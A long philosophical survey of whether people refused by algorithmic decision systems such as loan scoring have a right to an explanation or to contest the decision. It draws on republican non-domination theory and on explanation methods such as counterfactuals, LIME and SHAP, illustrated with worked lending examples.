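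Of these three, only the first is a power over people. The other two help to explain why nobody checks it. An explanation might therefore narrow the gap that opacity creates but leave the decision-making power unchanged. Maas also groups developers with deployers as the "shapers" of a system, which suits a critique of the whole industry but is less useful to a person who wants one refusal reversed.

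Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, contrasts someone who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave in a certain way with someone who gains the power to mistreat the slave directly, becoming a second master. A developer that sells a scoring tool which lenders can adjust or ignore resembles the persuader. It comes closer to being a second master if it can change the scores through a remote update and the lender grants or refuses loans automatically based on them.

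There are also cases in between. US courts use a tool called COMPAS when deciding whether to detain people before trial, and its developer, Northpointe, keeps its workings secret. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, such a change would have had to go through the proper legislative and judicial processes. A judge can still depart from the tool's advice in a particular case, but no single judge can check the developer's influence across all cases.

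### Private masters

For Pettit, legitimacy concerns only domination by the state, which he calls public domination. Private domination, by other people and organisations, is a matter of social justice. His examples in *Domination and Subordination* include the power of husbands over wives, employers over employees and corporations over consumers. As a remedy, he looks to contract, employment and corporate law, which can protect the weaker party directly or give her the means to protect herself, such as going to court or organising a strike. Welfare law matters too, because a person in desperate need may accept terms that put her in somebody's power.

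Strictly speaking, a bank that refuses loans at will is a private master rather than an illegitimate government. Pettit would have its customers complain to the state, whose inadequate laws allow the bank this power. The customers need laws that take away the bank's unchecked power over them, not a share in running it like the share citizens need in controlling the state. Those laws might well include a duty to hear challenges.

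The difference depends largely on whether people can leave. Pettit's theory of legitimacy is about a monopoly of power. He distinguishes three powers that a state might hold over its citizens: to keep them within its borders, to treat individuals as it likes rather than treating like cases alike, and to choose at will which uniform laws to impose. A constitution can remove the first by letting people leave, though they will still have to live under some state.

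A company can rarely stop its customers from leaving, but it may hold something like the other two powers, and scoring software affects these differently. A lender that applies one formula to everybody has less scope to pick on a particular applicant, which is a gain, but it is as free as before to choose the formula. If it shows an applicant that the formula treated her like everyone else, it answers a complaint that similar applicants were treated differently, but not her objection that irregular income should not count against her.

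Aytac thinks the division between public and private domination is outdated. He proposes to classify domination by the choices it threatens rather than by who holds the power. A husband who controls his wife's domestic life dominates her privately, but if he can also stop her exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen. Aytac argues that social media companies do the same to their users, and he calls this "quasi-public" domination.

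He gives two reasons for this. First, companies remove posts and suspend accounts under broad rules that they interpret themselves. Twitter, for example, suspended the account of a Boston legal charity after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Second, companies use algorithms to decide who sees what, and Aytac argues that this can make it harder for people to reason with their opponents. He concedes that the evidence for this is mixed, since some studies find that the effect of "echo chambers" has been overstated. The argument about removing posts is stronger because it depends only on companies having the power to remove them, however well they use it.

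Aytac thinks state regulation does not solve the problem, because laws against hate speech or incitement use contestable terms that companies have to interpret, and legislation tends to lag behind the technology. He is also not satisfied with Facebook's Oversight Board, an autonomous body that can uphold or reverse the company's decisions about content. Pettit requires people's access to influence to be unconditional, but the board's existence and functioning depend on the goodwill of corporate executives. The board is therefore a favour, like the independent examiner Pettit promised his students. Aytac prefers collective democratic control over the rules for content, though he leaves the details to later work.

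Aytac's argument doesn't make lenders quasi-public, because a refused loan restricts a person as a borrower, not as a citizen. But his reply to one defence of social media companies applies directly to lenders. The companies can say that they have given ordinary people far more ways to be heard than before. Aytac answers that a loan also gives a debtor more options when she takes it out, but her creditor may still dominate her afterwards.

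### Going elsewhere

A lender might deny that it interferes with anyone, since an applicant had no loan before she asked and has none after it refuses. Aytac quotes Pettit's claim that if you depend on someone for the resources you need to choose an option, that person has uncontrolled power over the choice and dominates you. So the lender's defence succeeds only if the applicant could get the money elsewhere.

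Some theorists think that competition can do most of what republicans want from contestation. If a worker could leave any job for another just as good, no employer would have power over her, and she would stay only as long as she consented. Pettit cites the political theorist Robert Taylor's book *Exit Left* and one of Pettit's own earlier articles in connection with this claim. The claim is attractive for loans. A lender that turns away good customers loses them to its rivals, and an applicant who can borrow from another lender will have her money well before any tribunal could hear her appeal.

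Pettit doubts that real markets work this way, and in the 2019 chapter he suggests that free movement between jobs might be only a utopian possibility. Workers are likely to lose something by moving, which gives their employer power over them. Even if they lost nothing, every firm might dominate its workers, so that leaving would only exchange one master for another. He calls such an arrangement structurally dominating, because it can arise without anyone imposing it.

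These doubts depend on how a particular market works, so they don't refute the case for exit. For social media, Aytac adds that a platform's value to each user rises with the number of other users, so the industry tends towards monopoly and a person who leaves loses her audience. Lending has no such tendency. But suppose that ten lenders compete for customers and all rely on scores from one developer. An applicant whose record wrongly shows an unpaid debt may then be refused by all ten, and switching lenders won't get her round the mistake. Lazar argues more generally that the more people rely on a piece of software, the more it centralises power.

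Competition can protect her only if at least one lender judges her independently. If none does, she needs someone who can correct the record, and an explanation that names the debt would at least tell her what to dispute. Exit doesn't help someone claiming a public benefit, because there is no rival department to apply to.

### If non-domination is the wrong ideal

Lazar is as worried as Aytac about the private power that computing creates, but he rests his case on three values other than republican freedom. *Negative liberty*, as he understands it, is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. *Relational equality* means that people recognise one another as moral equals and their institutions support this. *Collective self-determination* means that people together shape the terms on which they live.

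He briefly explains this choice in notes to both of his papers. He argues that eliminating the possibility of domination is impossible and trying to do so is undesirable, and that non-domination combines several concerns that explain more when considered separately. Because he measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference, his view is sometimes called "probabilistic". On this view, a lender that could refuse an applicant unfairly, but almost certainly won't, reduces her liberty very little.

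Pettit has a good answer to the charge of impossibility, though he directs it at another critic, the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Kolodny argues that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone is always unfree, since any group of others might band together against them. Pettit replies that you are dominated only if an existing agent can interfere with you, not if such an agent might merely come into being. He imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer as a group if each knows that the others would back him up if he started taunting. If they don't know this, the danger is real, but they are not yet a group with power over the newcomer.

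Republicans therefore have to deal only with powers that somebody actually holds, and Pettit asks for adequate rather than absolute security against them. That task is large but not impossible. His reply shows less convincingly that the task is always worth the cost. Setting up a tribunal to guard against a very unlikely abuse takes money from other things, and Lazar can fairly ask whether the gain in freedom justifies the spending.

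As for running different concerns together, Pettit accepts that slavery is wrong for several reasons, and that people may object to being ranked as inferiors as well as to being in another's power. This makes non-domination one important ideal among others, which may be less than some republicans hope for. But the probability of interference is only one reason for concern. Being in somebody's power is another, which a measure of risk leaves out and which remains however unlikely interference is. Lazar can accept this, since he can say that such power violates equality and self-determination.

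Most of what republicans say about AI decision systems would still hold if Lazar were right. He too denies that good results are enough, and he holds that even people who use power wisely need a right to hold it. In his account, legitimate power is limited to the minimum its purpose requires and follows public rules consistently. A person who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. There must also be ways to challenge decisions and, in the end, to replace those who make them. He applies these standards to companies as well as states whenever the stakes are comparably high and the company uses its power to govern, that is, to set and enforce an institution's norms. An explanation that gives the person no way to challenge the decision would therefore fail Lazar's test as well as Pettit's.

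Two republican conclusions would be weaker. One is that unchecked power over something important is always a serious loss of freedom, however small the risk of misuse. The other is that each individual must be able to personally hold the powerful to account. Lazar says that either the individuals a decision harms or the people's representatives may do this, which gives a legislature or a regulator a larger role than Pettit's insistence on individual influence suggests.

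### How far the standard reaches

Pettit's standard applies in full to public agencies that use AI decision systems on a state's own citizens, for instance to pay benefits or detain suspects. The citizens can't take their case to another state, and the agency remains responsible even if it buys the software from a private developer. Foreign nationals are a borderline case. Pettit says a state doesn't dominate people in any straightforward way by refusing to let them in, but cancelling the visa of a student who already lives there comes much closer to domination.

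The standard applies to companies by extension, and how far depends on the choice at stake and the person's alternatives. Pettit regards domination as clearly objectionable when it affects what he calls the basic liberties, such as managing one's affairs, moving home, entering contracts and getting access to material resources. He suggests that people have enough security in these liberties when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A large employer or a dominant lender could easily deprive them of that security. The state then has a duty to end their dependence, which it might do by opening the market to competitors, regulating the criteria that companies use or giving people a right of appeal.

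Pettit's standard hardly applies to a streaming service that recommends the wrong films, or to a shop whose software denies someone a discount. Pettit sees no need to protect people against relatively trivial penalties, and customers can go elsewhere. The standard applies strongly to the hardship scheme, because the scheme is public and its applicants may have nobody else to borrow from. If a private lender used the same software to refuse the same woman, its power over her would depend on whether anyone else would look at her application afresh.

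## What can an explanation do for the person who receives it?

A woman who has nobody else to borrow from must deal with the lender that refused her, and knowing why it refused helps her do so. Defenders of explanations therefore argue that people who understand a decision can plan around it, object to it and press for better rules. Some conclude that people have a right to an explanation from any organisation with enough power over their lives.

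### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its schoolteachers, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

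Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on a decision maker's discretion. To justify one, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burdens it imposes give nobody reasonable grounds to reject it.

The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to present their interests and values to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes being able to help shape the rules, work towards a goal under the existing ones, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities support one another. For example, it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post if a clerical error could keep you out and you had no way to correct it.

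Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty because of how modern institutions work. In a hierarchy, a few people have authority over many others, and nobody knows everything relevant to a decision, since officials know the rules and applicants know their own circumstances. Officials may therefore treat an applicant badly out of malice or ignorance. But hierarchies are also very useful, and Vredenburgh doesn't think every one of them owes people explanations that are burdensome to provide. She limits the right to institutions that people can't avoid, either because the institution can coerce them or because it distributes goods they can't reasonably do without. A private lender can meet this condition even though nobody has to apply to it.

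Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that people cannot avoid. This resembles the republican question of whether a person can go elsewhere, but she takes her theory of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and does not rely on Pettit. Both approaches also hold that an explanation given as a favour is not enough. Vredenburgh argues for a *claim right*, which puts the decision maker under a duty to explain. If people were merely free to ask, the decision maker could choose whether to explain, which would give it too much control.

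### Rules and reasons

Vredenburgh's right covers two kinds of explanation, both of which refer to the institution's rules. A *normative* explanation states the relevant rules and the main reasons in their favour. It helps people who want to influence a rule or object to how an official applied it. A *causal* explanation tells people what they would generally have to do to get the outcome they want. For example, if the loan scheme favours applicants who are likely to repay, a causal explanation might describe which habits and circumstances help borrowers to repay.

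Vredenburgh wants causal explanations to describe what produces good results in the world. This is different from telling an applicant which changes to her details would have raised her score, because the model may rely on proxies for those causes. An applicant who improves the proxies might get the loan and then find that she can't repay it.

A sceptic might reply that people who suspect unfair treatment need evidence, not explanations. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal equal employment agency.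 None of the employers had explained anything, so the evidence seems to have been enough to file it.

Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position, unlike him, don't have a lawyer for a father. If an employer rejects someone because of her credit score, she may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. Even if she knows the score was the reason, she has little to argue with until she knows why the employer thinks it matters.

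This is persuasive about what ordinary applicants can do with bare facts, but reasons without facts are not much more useful to them. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence unless she also has the evidence behind it. Stewart therefore wants people to have rights to evidence as well as to explanations. A loan applicant who got the reasons but never saw the file would have the opposite problem to Behm, who had a telling fact but lacked the employers' reasons.

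Vredenburgh's remaining question is cost. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be accurate but useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. The deployer could tailor each explanation to its reader, but that would be expensive and require collecting a lot of information about her.

Vredenburgh proposes that decision makers describe their rules at a high level, and that people have free access to experts and advocates who can help them use the descriptions. She illustrates the first part with an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, so people with seasonal or irregular work appeared to have a steady income even in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. The government sent many of them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people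 could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

For the second part, she cites an Indiana state senator's complaint about a pilot programme that automated welfare eligibility decisions. People received notices that they had failed to cooperate, and had no idea what this meant. Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which form or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

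The Australian example is strong because the method was both wrong and easy to describe. A neural network has no such simple method, and a simplified account of it may mislead. Vredenburgh accepts that a few systems will resist accurate explanation. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. She is more permissive about systems that distribute benefits, as long as applicants are about equally well placed to understand them.

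### Planning around a refusal

Vredenburgh's causal explanations are meant to help people act, and other defenders make this their central argument. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, begin with the long chains of plans that people make. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, so that she can drive to a better job and support her family. A refusal disrupts those later plans as well as her immediate finances. She has little reason to make long-term plans unless she can expect to find a way round such setbacks.

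One setback can lead to others. In a New Jersey study of people who had lost their driving licences, often for reasons unrelated to road safety, 42% reported also losing their jobs, and 45% of those who did said they hadn't found another.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use an idea from Pettit's later work in ethics, *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). Some goods are *robust*, meaning they reliably provide a benefit across a range of possible circumstances as well as in the actual ones. A friend, for example, favours you now and would still favour you if things became difficult. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is a robust good. A person who has it can get a refusal reversed and knows that she could get others reversed if they came. This knowledge gives her some peace of mind even when nobody is refusing her anything.

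The application to algorithms is theirs, not Pettit's. They also use "recourse" more broadly than Huang and Grote do, to include *appeal*, which means getting a decision reversed because the data behind it were faulty or incomplete. They call changing one's own circumstances "recourse narrowly conceived". The broader definition affects what their argument proves, because a person who could only adapt to correct decisions would still be at the mercy of mistaken ones. They say she would be at least as badly off as someone in an error-free system with no way to improve their result.

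Their model refusal letter tells the applicant which changes to her profile would produce a favourable outcome. If she thinks her profile should already reflect those changes, she can appeal to a named authority. Otherwise, she has until a stated date to make them and try again.

The letter includes a date because deployers update their models. Suppose a student learns that she needs a certain average grade to enter a computer science course, and spends a year retaking classes to reach it. If the university has meanwhile raised the threshold, she has wasted the year. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that the old conditions should remain valid for her until the date in the letter, or that whichever rules are more lenient should apply. They add that this works only if whoever gives the advice has enough institutional power to honour it. So by their own standard, recourse is robust only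 if something holds the deployer to its word. If the loan scheme may ignore its own letter, the applicant has only a forecast of how the scheme will behave.

### Where the 7,500 comes from

Such advice usually takes the form of a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones.

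Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the loan scheme looks at only two facts about an applicant:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments

The scheme approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. Our applicant has an income of 30,000 a year and one missed payment on record, so her score is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the scheme refuses her.

To compute a counterfactual explanation, the scheme's software looks for the application closest to hers that would have succeeded. If *x* is her application and *f* is the scoring formula, this is the alternative *x′* that makes the distance between *x* and *x′* as small as possible while keeping *f(x′)* at 1.0 or more. This formula is simple enough to work out by hand. She is 0.3 short, and each extra thousand of income adds 0.04, so she needs 0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5 thousand more. For a complicated model, the software can try many altered applications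 and keep the nearest one that passes, without access to the model's inner workings.

However, the developer has to choose what counts as "nearest". With no missed payments, the applicant would have scored 1.2 and got the loan on her present income. Whether that application is nearer to hers than one with 7,500 more income depends on how the developer weighs a missed payment against money. Developers who want to give practical advice also usually exclude changes that the person can't make. Nobody can go back and make a payment on time, so software with this restriction will give only the change in income. The scheme therefore tells her that an extra 7,500 a year would have been enough.

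Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give an example in which the best advice depends on how much effort each change is assumed to take. A university admits a student if half her SAT score divided by 1,500, plus half her grade average divided by 3, comes to at least 1. A student with an SAT score of 1,200 and an average of 3.0 could get in by adding 300 points to her test score or 0.6 to her average. If raising the average by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining 10 points on the test, the second option takes as much effort as gaining 60 points and is clearly easier. (They miscalculate this as 600 points, and so recommend retaking the test.) A student who is good at exams but weak at coursework might still do better with the test, but the software won't have this information about her.

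The loan applicant's letter gives her a target income of 37,500, which holds as long as she misses no more payments and the formula stays the same. She can work out whether a second job would get her there. She may conclude that she can't earn a quarter more, and stop wasting time on applications to this scheme. If she already earns 38,000, she knows that the scheme has the wrong figure for her income and that she has grounds for an appeal.

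She can't learn from the letter why the scheme requires this income or whether the requirement is sensible. She also can't learn that one missed payment counted against her as much as 12,500 of income would have counted in her favour. If the scheme recorded the missed payment by mistake, she can't tell that from the letter either.

Even as advice, an explanation may be of little use to a woman who has just lost most of her working hours. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry that people who receive unrealistic advice will blame themselves for failing to follow it. They propose to limit how much effort a recommendation may demand. If reversing the decision would take more effort than that, the deployer would tell the person that it is probably too onerous for her, though she may still try. The deployer could also count these cases, since a high number would suggest that the problem lies more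 with society than with the applicants.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also worry about who decides what a person can change. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account, though some researchers assume anyone can. A person may be able to make either of two changes but not both, such as working overtime to pay off her debts and going back to college. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also want relatives or appointed representatives to be able to act for people who can't act for themselves, such as a hospital patient on morphine who has a dispute with an insurer.

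### Dividing up the score

Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, report how much each input mattered to a result. They don't directly tell anyone what to change.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. For our loan scheme, whose formula is already simple, it would return roughly the weights the scheme uses. For a complicated model, it gives an approximation that holds only for applications similar to this one.

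SHAP divides the gap between a person's score and a baseline, such as the average score. In an insurance example from Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, the time a customer took to lodge a claim contributes +0.31 to the score and the amount claimed only +0.04. Suppose the loan scheme's average applicant earns 35,000 and has 0.2 missed payments, which gives an average score of 1.3. Our applicant scores 0.6 below that. Her income accounts for 0.2 points of the gap and her missed payment for 0.4.

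So a SHAP report would mainly point her to the missed payment, which gives her more reason to check her payment record. The counterfactual letter mentions only her income, which gives her a better idea of what to aim for. Both are accurate, but an applicant who got only one would not know what she was missing, and the people who run the scheme choose which to send.

The accuracy of explanations is in doubt when the model is complicated. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends these methods as approximations that scientists can use to form hypotheses, which they then test. That defence is reasonable in a laboratory, but a refused applicant usually can't run the tests.

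### Is there a right to any of this?

Some philosophers who agree that explanations can be useful deny that people have a right to them. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation based on reasons that the public can share, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole system. They argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object that defenders of such a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science.

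This last objection doesn't really apply to Vredenburgh, whose right covers every unavoidable hierarchy. One of her main examples is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which condemns a man without ever telling him the charge and uses no computers. The rest of the argument is harder to answer. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. A defender can reply that nobody knows in advance which cases these are. If the people running the loan scheme explained only the refusals they suspected were wrong, they would leave out the mistakes they had failed to notice. This reply is strongest where an explanation is easy to give and a mistake is serious, as with a refused benefit, but it does little to support a general right.

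Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the available explanations can do what people want them to do. Someone who is denied a mortgage may learn that her short loan history was the deciding factor. But a bank might use loan history because it shows how responsibly a person uses credit, or merely because it correlates with wealth. The second basis is less fair, and she can't tell which one the bank used unless she also learns why loan history mattered.

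Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to an explanation. In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify what made the difference to a decision. Even when it is possible, an automated system has no reasons of its own to give. And if people could demand the reasons of the organisation using the system, the right would be very burdensome, because companies and governments would face far more scrutiny than bank managers did.

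The comparison with the cloud is fair for the model itself, but the applicant can question the people who run the scheme, who chose to count missed payments and can be expected to defend that choice. Vredenburgh's normative explanations give the considerations that support a rule, and these exist whether or not a machine had any motives. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but replies that owners usually keep them secret. A right to explanation would forbid that secrecy, so the secrecy is hardly an argument against the right. The first obstacle remains serious for opaque models, because a deployer might be able to defend its general aims and still not know why its model refused this applicant.

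In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz criticize the interest in informed self-advocacy itself. An explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when a decision maker has to discover the right criteria as it goes along. An editor choosing among unusual manuscripts may be in this position, and she would probably choose worse books if she could use only criteria that she could state and others could check. They find a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation.

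Their argument has less force against the loan scheme, which set its criteria in advance and can show anyone the calculation, than against a lender whose model finds its own patterns in thousands of details. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, also think that society must face such trade-offs directly, and they call explainable AI "fool's gold". But it is unclear how steep the trade-off is. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability.

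Cordasco and Véliz still think that organisations sometimes owe people thorough explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already argued for such a right on grounds of trust. They say that people can't foresee everything a company will do with their data, so their consent is incomplete unless the company gives them some assurance that they can trust it. The company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is part of that assurance. One of their examples is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her credit limit was one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher, and a customer service representative blamed the algorithm.

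### What the critics would put in its place

Taylor's alternative is to judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is reason enough to act, however the system works. This would help a regulator who can compare thousands of decisions, but it would do much less for our applicant, because a system with an excellent overall record can still refuse her by mistake. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well judging outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and leaves this question for a more developed proposal.

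Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because a model's accuracy doesn't determine how good the final decisions are. In one experiment he describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without AI. Others who saw the answers of a system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with it. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate assistant than with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped making much effort.

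Explanations would not necessarily have helped. Buijsman reports that in several studies, people who saw feature scores or counterfactuals performed little or no better, and were no better at predicting what the system would do. He takes this to show that the current methods don't really explain. A few studies had better results when researchers designed explanations for the specific task. But the participants in these experiments were mostly using a system's advice to decide something, which is a different task from responding to a decision about oneself.

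He proposes making sure that somebody can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model. Deployers should avoid systems whose output is practically the decision, with a human merely checking it. They could still use opaque software in a supporting role. A loan officer might use it to find gaps in an application, then decide on grounds she can state. The applicant would get reasons from the person who acted on them, which is more than a counterfactual or a SHAP report can provide.

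*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, the research group MINT's summary of an article by Karlan and Kugelberg, describes the article as a call for more precision about when and why explanations matter. How much an explanation helps the loan applicant depends largely on what other rights she has. Vredenburgh herself presents the right to explanation as one of a package of rights that support each other. She writes that someone denied a benefit by the state can't use an explanation to overturn the decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether to appeal.

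## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

To decide whether to appeal, the loan applicant needs to know whether the refusal was a mistake. She can't learn this from advice on how to do better next time, because whoever gives that advice takes the refusal as correct. Such advice can even make a mistake harder to find.

### Someone else's missed payment

The scheme gave the applicant a score of 0.7, below the 1.0 needed for approval, because she earns 30,000 a year and has one missed payment on record. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, the applicant's score is 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, so the scheme should have approved her.

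The letter advises her to earn 7,500 more. The advice is accurate, because at that income she would pass even with the false record. But it gives her no reason to suspect an error, and she may spend a year looking for extra work to qualify for a loan she already qualifies for. If the scheme had told her that she would have got the loan if her record showed no missed payments, she would have known at once that something was wrong, because she has never missed one.

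The developer had a sensible reason to exclude that explanation, since it is useless as advice. Huang and Grote think that advising people and giving them grounds to object are aims that often conflict. Useful advice has to be about things people can change, but the facts that give them grounds to object, such as a decision's dependence on their race or age, tend to be ones they can't. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes.

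### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't observe this in advance, so it estimates the chance from what it knows about them. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore define three decisions, which may differ for the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve if *y* = 1, where *y* is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't.
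- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* stands for the person's true details, *p*(*x*) for the real probability that someone with those details repays, and *τ* for the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision is to approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability and *x̃* stands for the details on file.

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is wrong or because the file is wrong, as our applicant's is. Even a lender with a perfect model and perfect files would refuse some people who would have repaid, because it decides by probabilities.

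"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own standards. This helps a challenger, who can simply ask the lender to apply the principles it already has. But it excludes an applicant's possible complaint that a hardship scheme shouldn't count irregular income at all, because that is an objection to the principles themselves.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four levels of error, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

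| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from the one her true details warrant | Incorrect details on file, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for somebody with similar details | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
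| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for her or for somebody with similar details | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The usual kinds of explanation appear only in the two lower rows, even when the person combines them with common sense.

### Errors somewhere nearby

To illustrate this, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. The model refused one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, because such similar requests should get the same answer and asking for more money shouldn't help.

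Even if those intuitions are right, they show only that the model is wrong at one of the two amounts. The mistake might be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The paper's example is constructed, and I have simplified it slightly by changing a number.

Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of repaying a loan, and the lender requires a chance above 50%. The lender's model doubles the true figure, so it estimates 40% and correctly refuses her. It would approve someone with a 26% chance, because it would estimate 52%. This counterfactual exposes a real fault in the model, but the applicant who receives it has no claim to a loan.

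LIME, which estimates how much each input matters for applications like this one, provides even weaker evidence. For the German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which implies that borrowing more makes someone a safer customer. A model can get such a relationship backwards and still classify all similar applicants correctly.

An *anchor* is a set of conditions that almost always fixes the model's decision for similar applications. In the German data, a simpler model refused all 83 training cases that combined a certain current-account status with a loan term of more than 31 months. A loan officer might believe that applicants with good savings should get such loans, and ten of those 83 applicants had good savings. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that there is an error somewhere. That seems too cautious if the applicant meets a condition that is sufficient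 for approval, since refusing her was then wrong. But the officer's rule is then enough to show this, and the anchor adds little. Such rules also have exceptions, as when an applicant with a high salary is heavily in debt.

The German example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the closest counterfactual they could find among all the refused applicants, and they deliberately let the model overfit its data. The model was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A lender's model would probably do better, but the logical point doesn't depend on how often such cases occur.

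The counterfactual about missed payments is more useful to our applicant because she can check it against her own bank statements, without needing an intuition about how lending ought to work.

### Grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues think a false entry on file is one of three grounds on which a lender should reverse a decision. If the scheme trusts its model, it has to accept the score of 1.2 that the model gives on the correct details, because rejecting that score would mean doubting the model it uses for everybody else. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders show people the data behind a decision and give them *what-if access*, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative details.

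Another ground is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the developer could just as well have given the scheme a second model, with the same accuracy on past borrowers:

score = 0.2 + 0.03 × income in thousands − 0.1 × missed payments

On the recorded details, this gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.0, which is just enough for approval. The scheme would have accepted the applicant even with somebody else's missed payment on her file.

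Developers make many choices when they build a model. Some reflect what they know about lending, but others are conventional or arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different results for the same applicant, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. If an arbitrary choice made the difference between approval and refusal, the lender will struggle to defend the refusal on the evidence.

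Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower limit on the share of such models that are wrong about a person. Suppose 40 of 100 equally good models approve her and 60 refuse. If her details warrant a loan, 60 models are wrong, and if they don't, 40 are, so at least 40% are wrong about her. The proof assumes that her file is correct, so it applies better to an applicant who really did miss a payment than to ours.

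The 60 models that refuse her may all be right, so the disagreement doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. It is better evidence that the lender's data can't settle her case than that she deserves the loan. A lender could also reply that it has to use some model. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a weaker ground for challenging a decision than a false record, though it is a good reason for someone to review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender should sample the models at random, without regard to the person's details. Otherwise a determined challenger could keep training models until one approved her.

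The remaining ground is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a full-time job starting next month, but the formula has no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she should be able to submit it, because a decision maker who makes the best possible use of extra evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes than before. They compare her to a student accused of cheating who shows her professor earlier drafts of the essay.

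The professor can read the drafts and change his mind. The loan scheme has no model for how much a job contract should count, so somebody there has to judge. To contest the decision on this ground, the applicant needs a person to hear her as well as information about the decision.

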